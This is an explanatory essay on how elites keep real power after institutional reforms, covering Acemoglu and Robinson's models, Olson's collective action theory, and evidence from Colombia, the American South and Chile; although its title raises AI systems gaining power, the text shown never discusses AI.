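# Legal power and real power: how elites survive institutional reform, and whether AI systems could gain power while humans keep legal authority

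## Two sources of political power

Political power is the ability to decide the rules and policies that bind a whole society. Part of it comes from formal institutions, such as a constitution that sets out who may vote, hold office and make law. Another part comes from money, weapons, organisation and knowledge, and no constitution assigns it. Economists and political scientists distinguish the two mainly to explain what happens after a reform, because a reform can change one without changing the other.

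The standard puzzle comes from the Americas. Spanish colonial rule relied on the encomienda, a grant that gave a settler the labour and tribute of an indigenous community, and on the mita, a rotating draft of forced workers. Caribbean plantation colonies relied on slavery. In their lecture *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* (2008), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson trace how such systems ended. Slavery ended in the British Caribbean after 1834, in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888. Bolivia abolished its last official form of forced labour in 1952. Constitutions changed even faster. In the nineteenth century alone, Bolivia had eleven, Peru nine and Colombia eight.

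Farming in many of these countries nevertheless continued much as before, with large estates, cheap labour and the threat of violence against peasants. Sugar planters in the British Caribbean, Natal and Mauritius replaced their slaves with indentured workers from India. In the American South, low-wage plantation farming continued after emancipation.

Legal change sometimes achieves more. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) contrasts these cases with nineteenth-century Britain, where democratisation brought important changes in policy. It also reviews cross-country studies, and a good theory has to explain why some of them find that political institutions affect economic outcomes while others find no systematic difference in policy or growth between dictatorships and democracies.

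It also has to explain why low wages and large estates remained after slavery and the mita disappeared. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, point out that the usual economic account of persistence does not cover these cases. Economists had long known why a single arrangement can outlast its usefulness, as when typists keep the QWERTY keyboard because everyone else has learned it, but that reasoning applies only to an institution that stays in place.

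### De jure and de facto power

They define de jure power as the political power a group gets from political institutions, such as constitutions and electoral systems. De facto power comes instead from the group's wealth, weapons or ability to act together. What a group can achieve depends on the two combined.

Legal (de jure) power and actual (de facto) power can diverge widely, as they did in Chile. In 1970 Salvador Allende won the presidency with a plurality of the vote, and the constitution gave him the right to propose legislation and issue decrees. In 1973 the army overthrew him. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) uses the coup as its clearest example, since Allende had a great deal of de jure power but the generals had enough de facto power to override it.

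Force is only one source of real power. The wealthy can pay for lobbyists, bribes, party machines and hired gunmen. People with neither money nor office can gain power by organising, as medieval peasants did when they revolted, although no constitution gave them any power. People who control land and jobs have power over anyone who would lose a home or a wage by crossing them.

Education is a less visible source of power. In *On the Ruling Class* (1939), an early statement of the theory of elites, the Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca observed that learning the hieroglyphic script gave people access to public office in certain periods of ancient Egypt, and that lawyers hold a privileged position wherever legislation has become complicated. Priesthoods often tried to keep such knowledge scarce. The Druids of Gaul, for example, knew the Greek alphabet but would not let anyone write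 down their sacred literature, so pupils had to memorise it.

De facto power can be legal and benign, and people who are not rich can hold it too. Lobbying is lawful in most democracies, and a peaceful mass protest exercises de facto power just as a bribe does. The rich still have an advantage in it, partly because there are few of them.

### Why small groups organise more easily

Workers vastly outnumber landowners, but the larger group often loses a contest of strength. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that people with a shared interest do not necessarily act on it. This is called the collective action problem. If a campaign succeeds, every member of the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member does better by leaving the work to others, even when all of them agree on the goal.

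Whether a person gains by contributing to a political campaign depends on the size of the group that shares the benefit. Suppose that a $1,000 contribution to a lobbying campaign raises a group's joint income by $20,000, shared equally. A contributor in a group of ten landowners gets back $2,000, while a contributor in a group of a million workers gets back two cents. The campaign is equally worthwhile for each group as a whole, but only the landowner has a private reason to pay.

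Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), describes a further advantage of small groups. Ten people can see who has and hasn't contributed, and can bargain over it. In a group of a million, one person's refusal isn't noticeable enough to change what others do. Where members differ in size, the largest may have so much at stake that it supports the whole effort alone, while the rest benefit without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An elite with one dominant landowner may therefore need little solidarity to defend itself.

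Large groups can organise if they find what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union can make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association can reserve referrals and insurance for its members. But people who are already well placed can find such incentives more easily. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no job from which to exclude a free rider. Doctors and lawyers usually organised before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

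Mosca had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier by different reasoning. In his example, a hundred men who act together will defeat a thousand who are not in accord, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one at a time. He thought rule by an organised minority was "inevitable". Olson's argument supports the weaker claim that majorities have difficulty organising, and he specified the conditions under which that difficulty disappears. Revolts and general strikes do happen, but Acemoglu and colleagues concede that no satisfactory theory yet predicts when.

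### Three meanings of persistence

The claim that an elite "persisted" through a reform can mean that the same families stayed in power, that the same class did, or that the same policies continued regardless of who was in charge.

The most vivid evidence comes from families. The Ospina family supplied three presidents of Colombia between 1857 and 1950. Genealogical research that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce in their lecture found that 48 presidents of Central American countries, 25 of them in Costa Rica, descended from a single sixteenth-century conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. This is weaker evidence because the kinship is more distant. A man who lived four centuries ago may have an enormous number of descendants, so the count means little without knowing what share of the population, or of its educated part, also descended from him.

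Mosca explained such dynasties by arguing that ruling classes become hereditary "in fact if not in law". Children of the powerful grow up around public business, can afford a long education and know the right people, which helps them in competitive examinations and elections. Mosca noted that the sons, nephews and sons-in-law of deputies often sat in the English, French and Italian parliaments. But he held that old families fall when the skills that brought them to power lose their value, as happened to the Venetian nobles once they stopped commanding galleys and trading overseas.

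A class can survive the loss of its original families, since newcomers may buy the same estates and acquire the same interests. The families can also remain while the class changes character, as when the Southern planters, whose wealth had consisted mostly of slaves, became ordinary landlords after emancipation.

Policies can persist even when a different family or class takes power. Acemoglu and Robinson write that quite different groups took power in Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe, yet policy remained surprisingly similar. They connect this pattern with the "iron law of oligarchy" of the sociologist Robert Michels. They use "persistence" for economic institutions in a broad sense, such as how far the law protects ordinary people's property. Serfdom, arbitrary confiscation and barriers to entering a trade can each deny most of the population that protection, so the lack of protection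 can persist even when one of these replaces another.

An invented case shows how an elite can persist in one of the three senses but not in another. In one province, only forty sugar-growing families may sit in the assembly, and the law forbids indebted workers to leave an estate. A reform then opens the assembly to every adult. In one possible outcome, the forty families still win most of the seats twenty years later, but they have sold their cane fields, moved their money into shipping and repealed the debt law because it kept workers away from the docks. The families have survived, but the planter class and its policy have not. In a second outcome, the families have gone bankrupt, and buyers from the capital own the estates, fill the assembly and enforce the debt law as strictly as before. In a third, a smallholders' party has broken up the estates, but its leaders have kept the debt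 law because the state sugar board they run profits from cheap labour. A genealogist would find persistence only in the first outcome, while someone who counted the workers tied to their employers by debt would find it only in the second and third.

### Bribes, land titles and the limits of the distinction

A single political act can involve both de jure and de facto power. When a mine owner pays a legislator to vote down a safety law, the vote counts only because the constitution attaches it to the seat, but the money determines how the legislator votes. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this when they write that economic resources determine a group's ability to "use (or misuse)" existing political institutions. De facto power very often works through legal offices in this way, and its value then depends on what those offices can decide. There is no reason to bribe a member of a parliament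 that decides nothing. In such cases it helps to ask separately who had the legal right to make the decision and whose wishes it followed.

Sometimes the same people hold both legal and real power. A Mississippi sharecropper told a federal official in 1936 that the politician, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords. Where landowners also hold the offices, distinguishing the two kinds of power explains little about daily life. The distinction becomes useful when a reform removes landowners from office but lets them keep their land.

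Land raises a deeper difficulty, because ownership is itself a legal right. The legal theorist Robert Hale made the general point in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). A recent essay, *Are Markets Coercive?*, summarizes his argument: property is a right to exclude, the state backs that right with the threat of force, and exclusion restricts what other people can do. Morris Cohen's *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) treated private property and political sovereignty as alternative forms of government. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, the legal scholar Thomas Merrill accepts this view but argues that the relation between the two depends on whom the owner is dealing with. In his account, a strong system of property needs substantial help from the state against strangers and in dealings with buyers and sellers.

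On this view, a landlord who evicts a tenant for voting the wrong way depends on the law to do so. He needs a valid title, a court that will uphold it and an officer who will carry out the eviction. If the law supplies all of these, it seems wrong to call his power de facto.

The history of landholding strengthens the objection. After Kenya's independence, large farmers organised and won better agricultural policies than farmers got in some other African countries. But the large farms existed because British settlers had taken the land from Africans under colonial rule. The farmers' de facto power rested on resources that colonial law, backed by an army, had created.

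Acemoglu and colleagues, who also tell the Kenyan story, build this dependence into their theory. At any given time, political institutions determine who holds de jure power, and the distribution of resources determines who holds de facto power. Those who hold power choose the economic institutions, including property law, which shape the later distribution of resources. Law is therefore one of the causes of later de facto power.

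That answers the historical part of the objection but not Hale's, since the landlord needs the sheriff today. The better reply is that "de jure" is narrower here than "legal". It covers power that *political* institutions assign: the right to vote, to hold office, and to make law. A land title gives its owner a right to a field but not to his tenants' votes, so if he controls those votes, he does so without a rule that assigns them to him. The distinction is between rules about who governs and rules about who owns property. Both are law, and either can change without the other.

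Drawn there, the line still helps identify what a reform has changed. Extending the franchise changes who governs but leaves property titles intact, while a land reform may change who owns land without changing who governs. The line also shows where a landed elite is vulnerable, because people who gain the power to make law can, in principle, rewrite property law and take away the resources on which the old elite relies.

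Power that comes from mobilising people fades quickly, because crowds go home and the circumstances that favour a coup pass. Groups that have won by force therefore often write new rules. General Pinochet, who led Chile's 1973 coup, had a new constitution drawn up in 1980, although the coup had shown that the army could ignore the old one. The English Parliament, which had needed a Dutch army to remove James II in 1688, likewise wrote its gains into law while it was strong. Wealth lasts longer and can pay for influence year after year. A newly enfranchised majority thus tends to hold the less durable kind of de facto power, and has good reason to secure its gains in law before that power fades.

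Scholars disagree about what usually happens next. Some argue that an elite makes up for lost legal power by investing more in de facto power, so economic institutions change little or not at all. Others argue that legal rights do change who governs, because people who gain votes and offices use them to win different policies and, in time, a different distribution of resources. A third group argues that elites survive by writing or exploiting the rules to their own advantage, or through successors who take their places and govern much as they did.

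## The view that elites make up for lost legal power

A landowner who loses control of the legislature still wants cheap labour, and he usually still has money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, he responds by spending more on de facto power, which partly or completely offsets his loss of legal power. They call a complete offset "invariance", meaning that political institutions change but the probability of each economic outcome stays the same.

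This view could explain why elites fought so hard to keep workers from voting, even though low-wage plantation farming did not end soon after workers got the vote. On this view, the vote gives workers real power, so elites have reason to resist it, and landowners spend resources to offset that power once workers have it.

The theory also doesn't rely on national character to explain why a new democracy disappoints. In *Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, a lecture for economics students, Acemoglu (2019) points to what the old elite stands to gain and what it can still do, while some commentators conclude that the country lacks a culture of democracy. The theory has been widely influential. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the 2008 article in its scientific case for that year's economics prize, among the work that explains why institutions persist and why they change.

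### A single contest

The 2006 paper reduces the argument to a contest over the labour market between a small number of landowners and a very large number of workers. If the workers win, landowners must compete for labour and make no special profit. If the landowners win, they act together as a single buyer of labour and hold wages down, and each of them gains R. Economists call this kind of income, which people earn only because the rules favour them, a rent.

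The contest has three stages.

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on political influence. If their spending adds up to S, the elite's power is φS. The number φ (phi) measures how much power a unit of money buys. It is high where judges take bribes and low where the police protect voters.
2. Chance determines how well the citizens organise. Their power is a random number ω (omega), usually small but occasionally large, as in a year of strikes or revolt. In a democracy they also receive a fixed bonus η (eta), which stands for their legal advantage.
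3. The stronger side chooses the labour institutions. The elite therefore wins if φS is at least ω in a dictatorship, or at least ω + η in a democracy.

The landowners must pay before they know ω, so they are buying a probability. Let F(x) be the probability that ω is below x, and let f(x) be its density, which measures how fast that probability rises as x grows. In a democracy a landowner who spends θ (theta) can expect a net gain of

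F(φS − η) × R − θ.

One more unit of spending costs him 1. It adds φ to the elite's power, which raises the chance of winning by φ times the density, and winning is worth R to him. He stops when the cost and the benefit of the last unit are equal:

φ × f(φS − η) × R = 1.

In a dictatorship the condition is the same without η. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the density falls steadily as x rises, so only one value of x can satisfy the condition. The elite's lead is therefore the same in a democracy (φS − η) as in a dictatorship (φS). Since the lead determines the elite's chance of winning, that chance is also the same. Total spending is higher in a democracy by η/φ, exactly enough to cancel the citizens' bonus.

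Landowners keep buying influence until a little more is no longer worth its price. That point depends on how much cheap labour is worth to them and how much influence money can buy. The citizens' bonus changes only how much the landowners must spend to reach it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Acemoglu and Robinson. Suppose that ω follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability that it exceeds any number x is e^(−x). There are ten landowners, φ is 1 and R is 10. The condition for the last unit of spending becomes 10 × e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = 2.3. In a dictatorship, the landowners spend a total of 2.3 and win with probability 0.9.

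Now the workers get the vote, and η is 1. If the landowners still spent 2.3, their chance of winning would drop to 0.73. Instead they raise their spending to 3.3, about 0.33 each, which returns their chance to 0.9 and leaves the workers' prospects unchanged.

With this distribution, the elite's chance of winning is always 1 − 1/(φR). It depends on rents and the power of money, but not on the bonus η.

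| Rent R | Power of money φ | Spending in dictatorship | Spending in democracy (η = 1) | Elite's chance of winning, either regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.50 |

When money buys half as much influence, the landowners spend more and still win less often. An increase in lobbying or bribery is therefore poor evidence that an elite is getting stronger.

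A large enough bonus η can prevent the elite from ever winning in a democracy. Suppose no landowner expects the others to pay. Anyone who acts alone must cover all of η and then add 2.3 for a 0.9 chance of gaining 10, so he will pay only if η + 2.3 is less than 9. Once η is above about 6.7, "nobody pays" is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that no landowner gains by changing course alone.

The old equilibrium, in which everyone pays, still exists alongside the new one until η reaches about 88. Each landowner will pay at most 9 for his expected rent, so the ten of them will pay at most 90 in total, and they need η + 2.3. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what landowners expect of one another, so the same constitution could produce a dominant elite in one country and a defeated one in another.

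Acemoglu and Robinson find a similar possibility in their 2008 model, but their condition for it tests only whether a member gains by paying a little. That test would set the lower threshold too low here. When η is 1, a small payment is wasted, but a landowner who paid 3.3 would be 5.7 better off, so "nobody pays" is not yet stable.

### Repeated contests

In the 2008 model, the contest recurs in every period. The winner chooses the labour institutions for that period and whether the country will be a democracy in the next. The landowners therefore fight for the present rent and for a better position in later contests. The more they value the future, the more that position matters to them.

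In this model, democracy arises when citizens happen to be strong and use the moment to change the constitution. In a different theory by the same two scholars, elites give citizens the vote because they fear a revolt.

Invariance still holds if money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship, but Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as a special case. A free press, courts and honest elections may make bribes and threats less effective, so that φ is lower in a democracy. The elite then makes up for only part of the legal power it lost. In the worked example, suppose that democracy brings a bonus of 1 and halves φ. The elite's chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.14 if it spent no more than before. Raising its spending from 2.3 to 5.2 brings its chance back up to 0.8.

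If elites only partly make up for their lost legal power, each regime is more likely to follow itself than to follow the other, a property called state dependence. For example, if the elite wins with probability 0.8 in a democracy and 0.9 in a dictatorship, democracy follows democracy one time in five but follows dictatorship only one time in ten. Either regime can still be replaced by the other.

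The elite's foresight also leads to two counterintuitive results. A patient elite represses more because it gives more weight to the future benefits of staying in control, whereas patience usually helps people reach good outcomes. A larger legal advantage for citizens can also make the elite more likely to win, because landowners would lose more under democracy and so fight harder to avoid it.

The second result is strange, but it deserves less attention than it attracts. In the worked example, if landowners value next period's income at 90 percent of today's, raising η from 1 to 5 increases their chance of winning only from 0.901 to 0.904. Acemoglu and Robinson also show that the direction of the effect becomes uncertain once democracy makes the elite's use of money less effective.

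### Captured democracy

In the basic 2008 model, an elite that becomes stronger than the citizens under democracy abolishes it. Many real elites, however, live with elections for decades and still get the labour laws they want. To represent this, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that overthrowing a constitution takes more power than changing economic policy. An elite only slightly stronger than the citizens can therefore set the labour rules but cannot end democracy. The result is a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions favour the elite.

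Citizens have a reason to keep such a system. Whoever holds office at the start of a period chooses which public services to provide, so a democracy provides the ones citizens value. If they value those services enough, they will defend democracy even if it leaves their wages low.

The model's most surprising implication is that labour repression can be more likely in a captured democracy than in a dictatorship. In a democracy, extra spending by the elite raises both the chance of low wages today and the chance of gaining the lead it needs to end democracy. In a dictatorship, the elite is already protected because citizens would need a large lead to overthrow the regime. More spending adds little to that protection, so the elite spends less and loses the contest over wages more often.

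In the invented example, suppose ending democracy is worth 1 to each landowner in today's money and requires a margin of 2.3. Landowners then impose low wages with probability 0.95 in a democracy and 0.90 in a dictatorship, and democracy survives about half the time. Landowners still prefer dictatorship, because it gives them nearly the same result for less money.

This ranking depends on the technical assumption that very high levels of citizen power are always less likely than slightly lower ones. Acemoglu and Robinson note that without this assumption, repression may be no more common in democracy than in dictatorship. The general idea of capture is more robust than the claim that democracy makes repression more likely.

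Village government in the Indian state of Maharashtra may be a real case. Acemoglu draws on research there by Siwan Anderson, Patrick François and Ashok Kotwal. Elections are free, with little fraud or coercion, and villagers believe that the voting works. Yet landowners from the Maratha caste dominate local politics, which often harms programmes for the poor. Wages are lower in the villages they dominate, and poor soil cannot explain this, because the land there is more productive and farm profits are higher. However, all the villages compared hold elections, so the comparison does not show whether wages would be higher or lower under a dictatorship.

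### How much depends on the assumptions

Acemoglu and Robinson call exact offset "special", and their longer working paper lists several assumptions behind it. One is that legal power and bought power add together. The bonus η raises the citizens' strength by the same amount in quiet years and in years of revolt, and the power that elites buy can cancel it unit for unit.

A small change to the worked example shows how much the result depends on this. Suppose that democracy doubles the citizens' power instead of adding 1 to it. Average citizen power still rises from 1 to 2, but now the elite's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.8, even though it raises its spending from 2.3 to 3.2. Doubling makes the citizens much stronger in their best years, and guarding against those years is no longer worth what the elite would have to spend.

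There is no strong reason to think that votes add to a group's real power rather than multiply it. A right to hold meetings may matter little to people with no organisation and a great deal to people who already have one. A landlord who can tell his tenants how to vote may even gain when they get the vote. In such cases, legal and real power interact in ways that a sum cannot represent.

The model assumes a constant price for influence, so the hundredth bribe buys as much power as the first. If each further unit of influence costs a landowner more than the last, the offset is only partial, as the 2008 article acknowledges. The model also sets no limit on what landowners can afford. In the worked example, if η were 80, each landowner would have to spend 8.2 to gain an expected 9. An elite whose wealth is tied up in land might be unable to raise that sum, even if it were worth spending.

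Another premise is that members of the elite share the same interests. In the model, every landowner has the same interest in low wages, but a factory owner may want workers to be free to leave the estates. Robinson (2010), in *Elites and Institutional Persistence*, treats division within an elite as a source of change. In his account, the Southern planters' cohesion helped them make up for what they lost after the Civil War. In South Africa in 1994, by contrast, the white political elite lost power while much of the white economic elite stayed in place.

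Even landowners who agree must persuade one another to pay. In the worked example, each landowner considers only his own rent of 10 and ignores the 90 that the other nine would gain. If all ten acted as one, they would spend 4.6 and win with probability 0.99. Free riding lowers that probability to 0.90. In the working paper, when members may contribute unequally, the elite is strongest if a single member pays for everything, which recalls Olson's point about groups with one dominant member. Free riding weakens an elite, but invariance still holds because the elite can fully offset a reform from its lower starting point.

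The assumption about citizens is the most questionable. Citizens in the model never invest in power because each has too little at stake to do so alone, as in Olson's account of large groups. But the model also draws their organised strength afresh in every period. A union founded in one period therefore adds nothing to citizens' strength in the next, and neither does a party, a newspaper or a generation of experienced organisers.

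The working paper grants that parties and freedom of association may help citizens act together, but it represents this help as a fixed bonus, η. This assumption rules out one of the main ways legal rights might matter, which is by letting citizens build up strength year after year. If the right to organise had that effect, the elite would have to spend more and more to offset it, and invariance could hold for the first few elections but fail later.

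### Evidence that elites respond

Economic institutions may stay the same after a reform because the elite made up for its lost legal power, or because the reform transferred little legal power in the first place. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the economists Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui explain the similar policies of democracies and dictatorships in roughly the second way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to look for extra effort by the elite after it loses office.

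Colombia offers an unusually direct test of this view. In the late 1970s guerrillas began to kidnap and extort landowners, and local elites created militias that the army often tolerated. In 1988 the country began to elect its mayors directly, partly to bring the excluded left into politics. *The Real Winner's Curse* (Fergusson, Querubin and colleagues, 2020) compares towns where a left-wing candidate narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where one narrowly lost. Chance largely decides very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

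A narrow left-wing victory led to 5 to 7.3 more violent events involving right-wing paramilitaries per 100,000 inhabitants each year, an increase equal to two to three times the sample average. The increase was concentrated around the next local election, as one would expect if the aim was to stop the left from winning again. Fergusson also reports, in slides on the study (*The Real Winner's Curse*), that left-wing incumbents were at a large disadvantage in the next election.

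Several checks support the offset explanation. Guerrilla and government violence did not rise after narrow left-wing victories, and paramilitary violence did not rise after narrow victories by other parties. Paramilitary violence did not differ between the two groups of towns in the year before the election. Left-wing mayors were also not more corrupt or less competent than other mayors by the available measures.

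The study covers only 152 close races and excludes large cities. Its data record paramilitary attacks but not orders from landowners, so the evidence linking the attacks to local elites comes from the history of the militias. The results show that someone responded to the loss of office with force, which is the mechanism the theory proposes, but they don't show that this response fully cancelled the effect of the election, as invariance would require.

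Fergusson and colleagues also review cases with the opposite result. In India, a larger share of Muslim politicians in state assemblies led to fewer riots between Hindus and Muslims. Fergusson and colleagues propose that elites turn to violence only if the newcomers' policies threaten them and they have armed groups that the state will not restrain. In the model, this means R and φ must both be high. On this account, the offset occurs only in some countries.

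In another study of Colombia, Carreri and Dube (2017) found that when the price of oil rose, areas that depended more on oil elected more legislators from parties that had colluded with paramilitaries. Fewer candidates ran in local elections there, and winners had wider margins. This fits the prediction that larger rents lead to more capture. But oil money could also have strengthened armed groups directly, which would raise φ as well as R.

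### Which reforms the theory favours

If elites can offset a change in the constitution, reformers have to change something else as well. In the model, they can reduce what the elite gains from favourable rules, for example by giving workers other places to earn a living. Or they can reduce how much power the elite gets from money and force, for example by protecting voters from local violence or preventing a few families from controlling parties.

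Acemoglu and Robinson argue that reforms that do both at once may be much more effective. In the worked example, cutting R from 10 to 4 lowers the elite's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, halving φ lowers it by 10, and doing both lowers it by 40, from 0.90 to 0.50. The combined reform, unlike either reform alone, also makes "nobody pays" an equilibrium in a democracy with a bonus of only 1, because a landowner acting alone would have to spend 3.4 for an expected gain of 2.

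In the model, legal change alone can still make democracy permanent if it is large enough to make the elite give up trying to offset it. This suggests that small extensions of citizens' rights may achieve little.

The authors' main example of a combined reform is England after 1688, when Parliament gained power over taxation and the Crown lost its ability to grant trading monopolies. They similarly attribute the fall of the Southern planters in the mid-twentieth century to cotton-picking machines, which made cheap labour less valuable, and to Black migration and the civil rights movement, which weakened the planters' control.

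The theory was partly built to explain these cases, so they are not independent tests of it. A comparison within Germany is more informative. Between 1792 and 1815, French armies abolished guilds and feudal privileges in some German territories but not others. After Napoleon fell, Prussia took over some of the reformed territories, while the old elites returned in others, such as Hanover. Robinson reports that town growth sped up after 1850 in all parts of Germany, but most in the reformed territories that went to Prussia. In the reformed territories where the old elites returned, it sped up no more than in territories that had not been reformed.

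The theory predicts this if new laws last only where the people who want to reverse them have lost the means to do so. But the Prussian territories differed in other ways too. They included some of the richest coalfields in Europe, and coal would have drawn people into towns after 1850 whoever governed them.

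## The view that legal rights change who governs

The opposing view is that votes change what governments do because politicians need the support of whoever can vote. The best-known theory of this kind comes from Acemoglu and Robinson, who published it several years before their offset model. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they ask why nineteenth-century European elites gave poor men the vote when they could expect higher taxes to follow. The elites could instead have kept power and paid the poor to stay quiet, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed a promise to keep paying.

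### Why the vote is more credible than a promise

The argument rests on the fact that power from mobilising people soon fades. When a slump or a lost war lets the poor threaten a revolution, the elite can calm them by taxing itself and sharing out the money. Once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to continue, and everyone knows this in advance. The vote is a more durable concession because it lets the majority set taxes even when there is no threat of revolution.

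Economists call this a commitment problem, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites it as a reason why harmful institutions last.

In the model, the poor can mount a revolution in any given year with probability q. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth. Taxes have a ceiling because, above a certain rate, people move their work to where it can't be taxed.

Some invented numbers show how the choice works. A poor household has 40 a year when the rich pay no tax and 70 when they pay the highest workable tax. A revolution would leave it with 60 a year permanently. Households value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The vote brings 70 every year, so they prefer it to revolution. A promise brings 70 now, but afterwards only in years when the poor can threaten revolution again. It is therefore worth as much as a steady income of

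70 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 30.

If the threat returns one year in ten, the promise is worth 45.7 a year, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it returns four years in five, the promise is worth 64.6, and the elite can keep power by paying.

A well-organised working class is thus less likely to win the right to vote, because its constant pressure makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it became an effective democracy in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote earlier.

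Between these extremes, in some cases neither an immediate grant of the vote nor a permanent refusal is stable. Suppose the threat returns three years in ten. Workers who expected to win the vote at the next uprising would accept a year's money now, so the elite would gain by delaying. But workers who expected only money at every uprising would revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition that states their result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

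Historians dispute how often fear of revolution explains democracy. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots, and the Act of 1867 followed disturbances in Hyde Park. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024), the economist Martin Osborne argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence.

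In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examines every democratisation since 1800. He concludes that theories of deliberate choice, including this one, may help explain up to about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers lost control through their own errors. This is a serious objection to the theory's account of why democracy begins, but people who gain the vote through a ruler's mistake can still use it.

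### How the two theories fit together

The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. The model also gives the elite no way to buy back influence after the reform, whereas in the offset model the elite does so.

In their strongest forms, the two theories contradict each other. Under invariance, the vote does not change the elite's chance of winning, so workers who foresaw this would not call off a revolution in exchange for the vote. In the example above, suppose the elite still gets its way in some years of democracy and pays nothing in those years. The vote then prevents a revolution only if the elite wins less than a third of the time, and the landowners in the earlier example of full offset won far more often than that, nine times in ten.

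In the working paper on their offset model, Acemoglu and Robinson write that their previous work emphasised how democracy favours citizens, but that this may not hold if the elite can gain enough de facto power under democracy. If so, the commitment theory describes countries where elites cannot regain much of the power they lose. Where they can regain part of it, the vote would be only a partial commitment. Researchers have studied three reforms that help to show how much elites can regain.

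### Literacy tests in the American South

The US Constitution had protected Black men's right to vote since 1870, but Southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other barriers around 1900. Seven states still used literacy tests in 1965. Local registrars decided who passed, and they failed Black applicants with college degrees.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished these tests and let the president send federal examiners to register voters. It also required some states to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their election rules. Between 1964 and 1968, average Black registration rose from 33.8 to 56.5 percent in the seven states with literacy tests, and from 60 to 71.4 percent in the four Southern states without them.

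*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines whether places that gained voters also gained state money. Because the tests kept mainly Black citizens from voting, abolishing them should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents. Cascio and Washington measured how far state aid shifted towards these counties within the seven states, then subtracted the corresponding shift in the other four. This is a difference-in-differences design with an added comparison between counties.

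For every ten percentage points of Black population, a county's state aid per person grew about 4.3 percent more in the seven states than in the other four. For the average county in those seven states, which was 29 percent Black, that meant 12.4 percent more aid over roughly twenty years. Turnout in presidential elections followed the same pattern. Almost three quarters of state aid went to education, and the share of Black teenagers in school also rose in the places that gained aid.

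Much of this came from white politicians changing their behaviour, since the South had no Black governors in the period and few Black state legislators. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, promised "segregation forever" in his 1963 inaugural address, but in his 1971 address he declared that Alabama belonged to Black and white people alike.

The estimates have weaknesses. Cascio and Washington have aid figures for only two years before the Act, 1957 and 1962, so they can say little about earlier trends. Their year-by-year estimates are statistically significant only in 1977. The result also depends on giving populous counties more weight, which they justify because they want the effect on the average person and because counties do not set state budgets. But it holds when they control for school desegregation, civil rights activism and federal aid to poor districts.

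The data end in 1982, when preclearance was in force. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed it. The gains that Cascio and Washington measured therefore come from a period of close federal supervision and may not be a good guide to what the same legal right achieves without it.

### The secret ballot in Chile

Rural workers in Chile could vote before 1958, but not in secret. Each party printed its own ballots, so a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Many large estates housed permanent workers, called inquilinos, and the owner could expel any who voted against his wishes. The economist David Ricardo wrote in 1824 that such votes in Britain really belonged to the landlord.

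Baland and Robinson (2006) explain in *Land and Power* why landlords could control their workers' votes more cheaply than party agents could. A landlord cannot see how hard each man works, so he offers better terms than the man could get elsewhere and threatens to dismiss him if the results are poor. Because the worker would lose those terms, the landlord can use the same threat to control his vote without paying him what it is worth. A party agent cannot make this threat and must pay each voter in full. Parties therefore bought votes in bulk from landlords, with money, favours or policies.

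In these conditions, a wider franchise could strengthen the landed elite. Bismarck supported extending the vote in Germany in 1871 because he expected landlords' control of rural voters to outweigh the growing influence of urban workers. Some progressive Chileans opposed wider suffrage in 1874 for the same reason.

Laws requiring a secret ballot were not always enough either. Until France introduced an effective secret ballot in 1913, officials could often identify a vote from the thickness, colour or size of the paper.

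Chile's reform of May 1958 replaced the party ballots with a single official ballot listing every party. Baland and Robinson compare the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and by 16.2 points in the rest. Municipalities with more inquilinos had voted more heavily for the right in 1957, but by 1965 they no longer did.

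Other things also changed over those eight years. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, won over many rural voters, the electorate grew, and another 1958 law banned electoral pacts between parties. When Baland and Robinson allow each province to have its own trend, their estimates weaken and some lose statistical significance. The effect in the 1961 election is also smaller and less certain, although they had expected voters and parties to take time to adjust.

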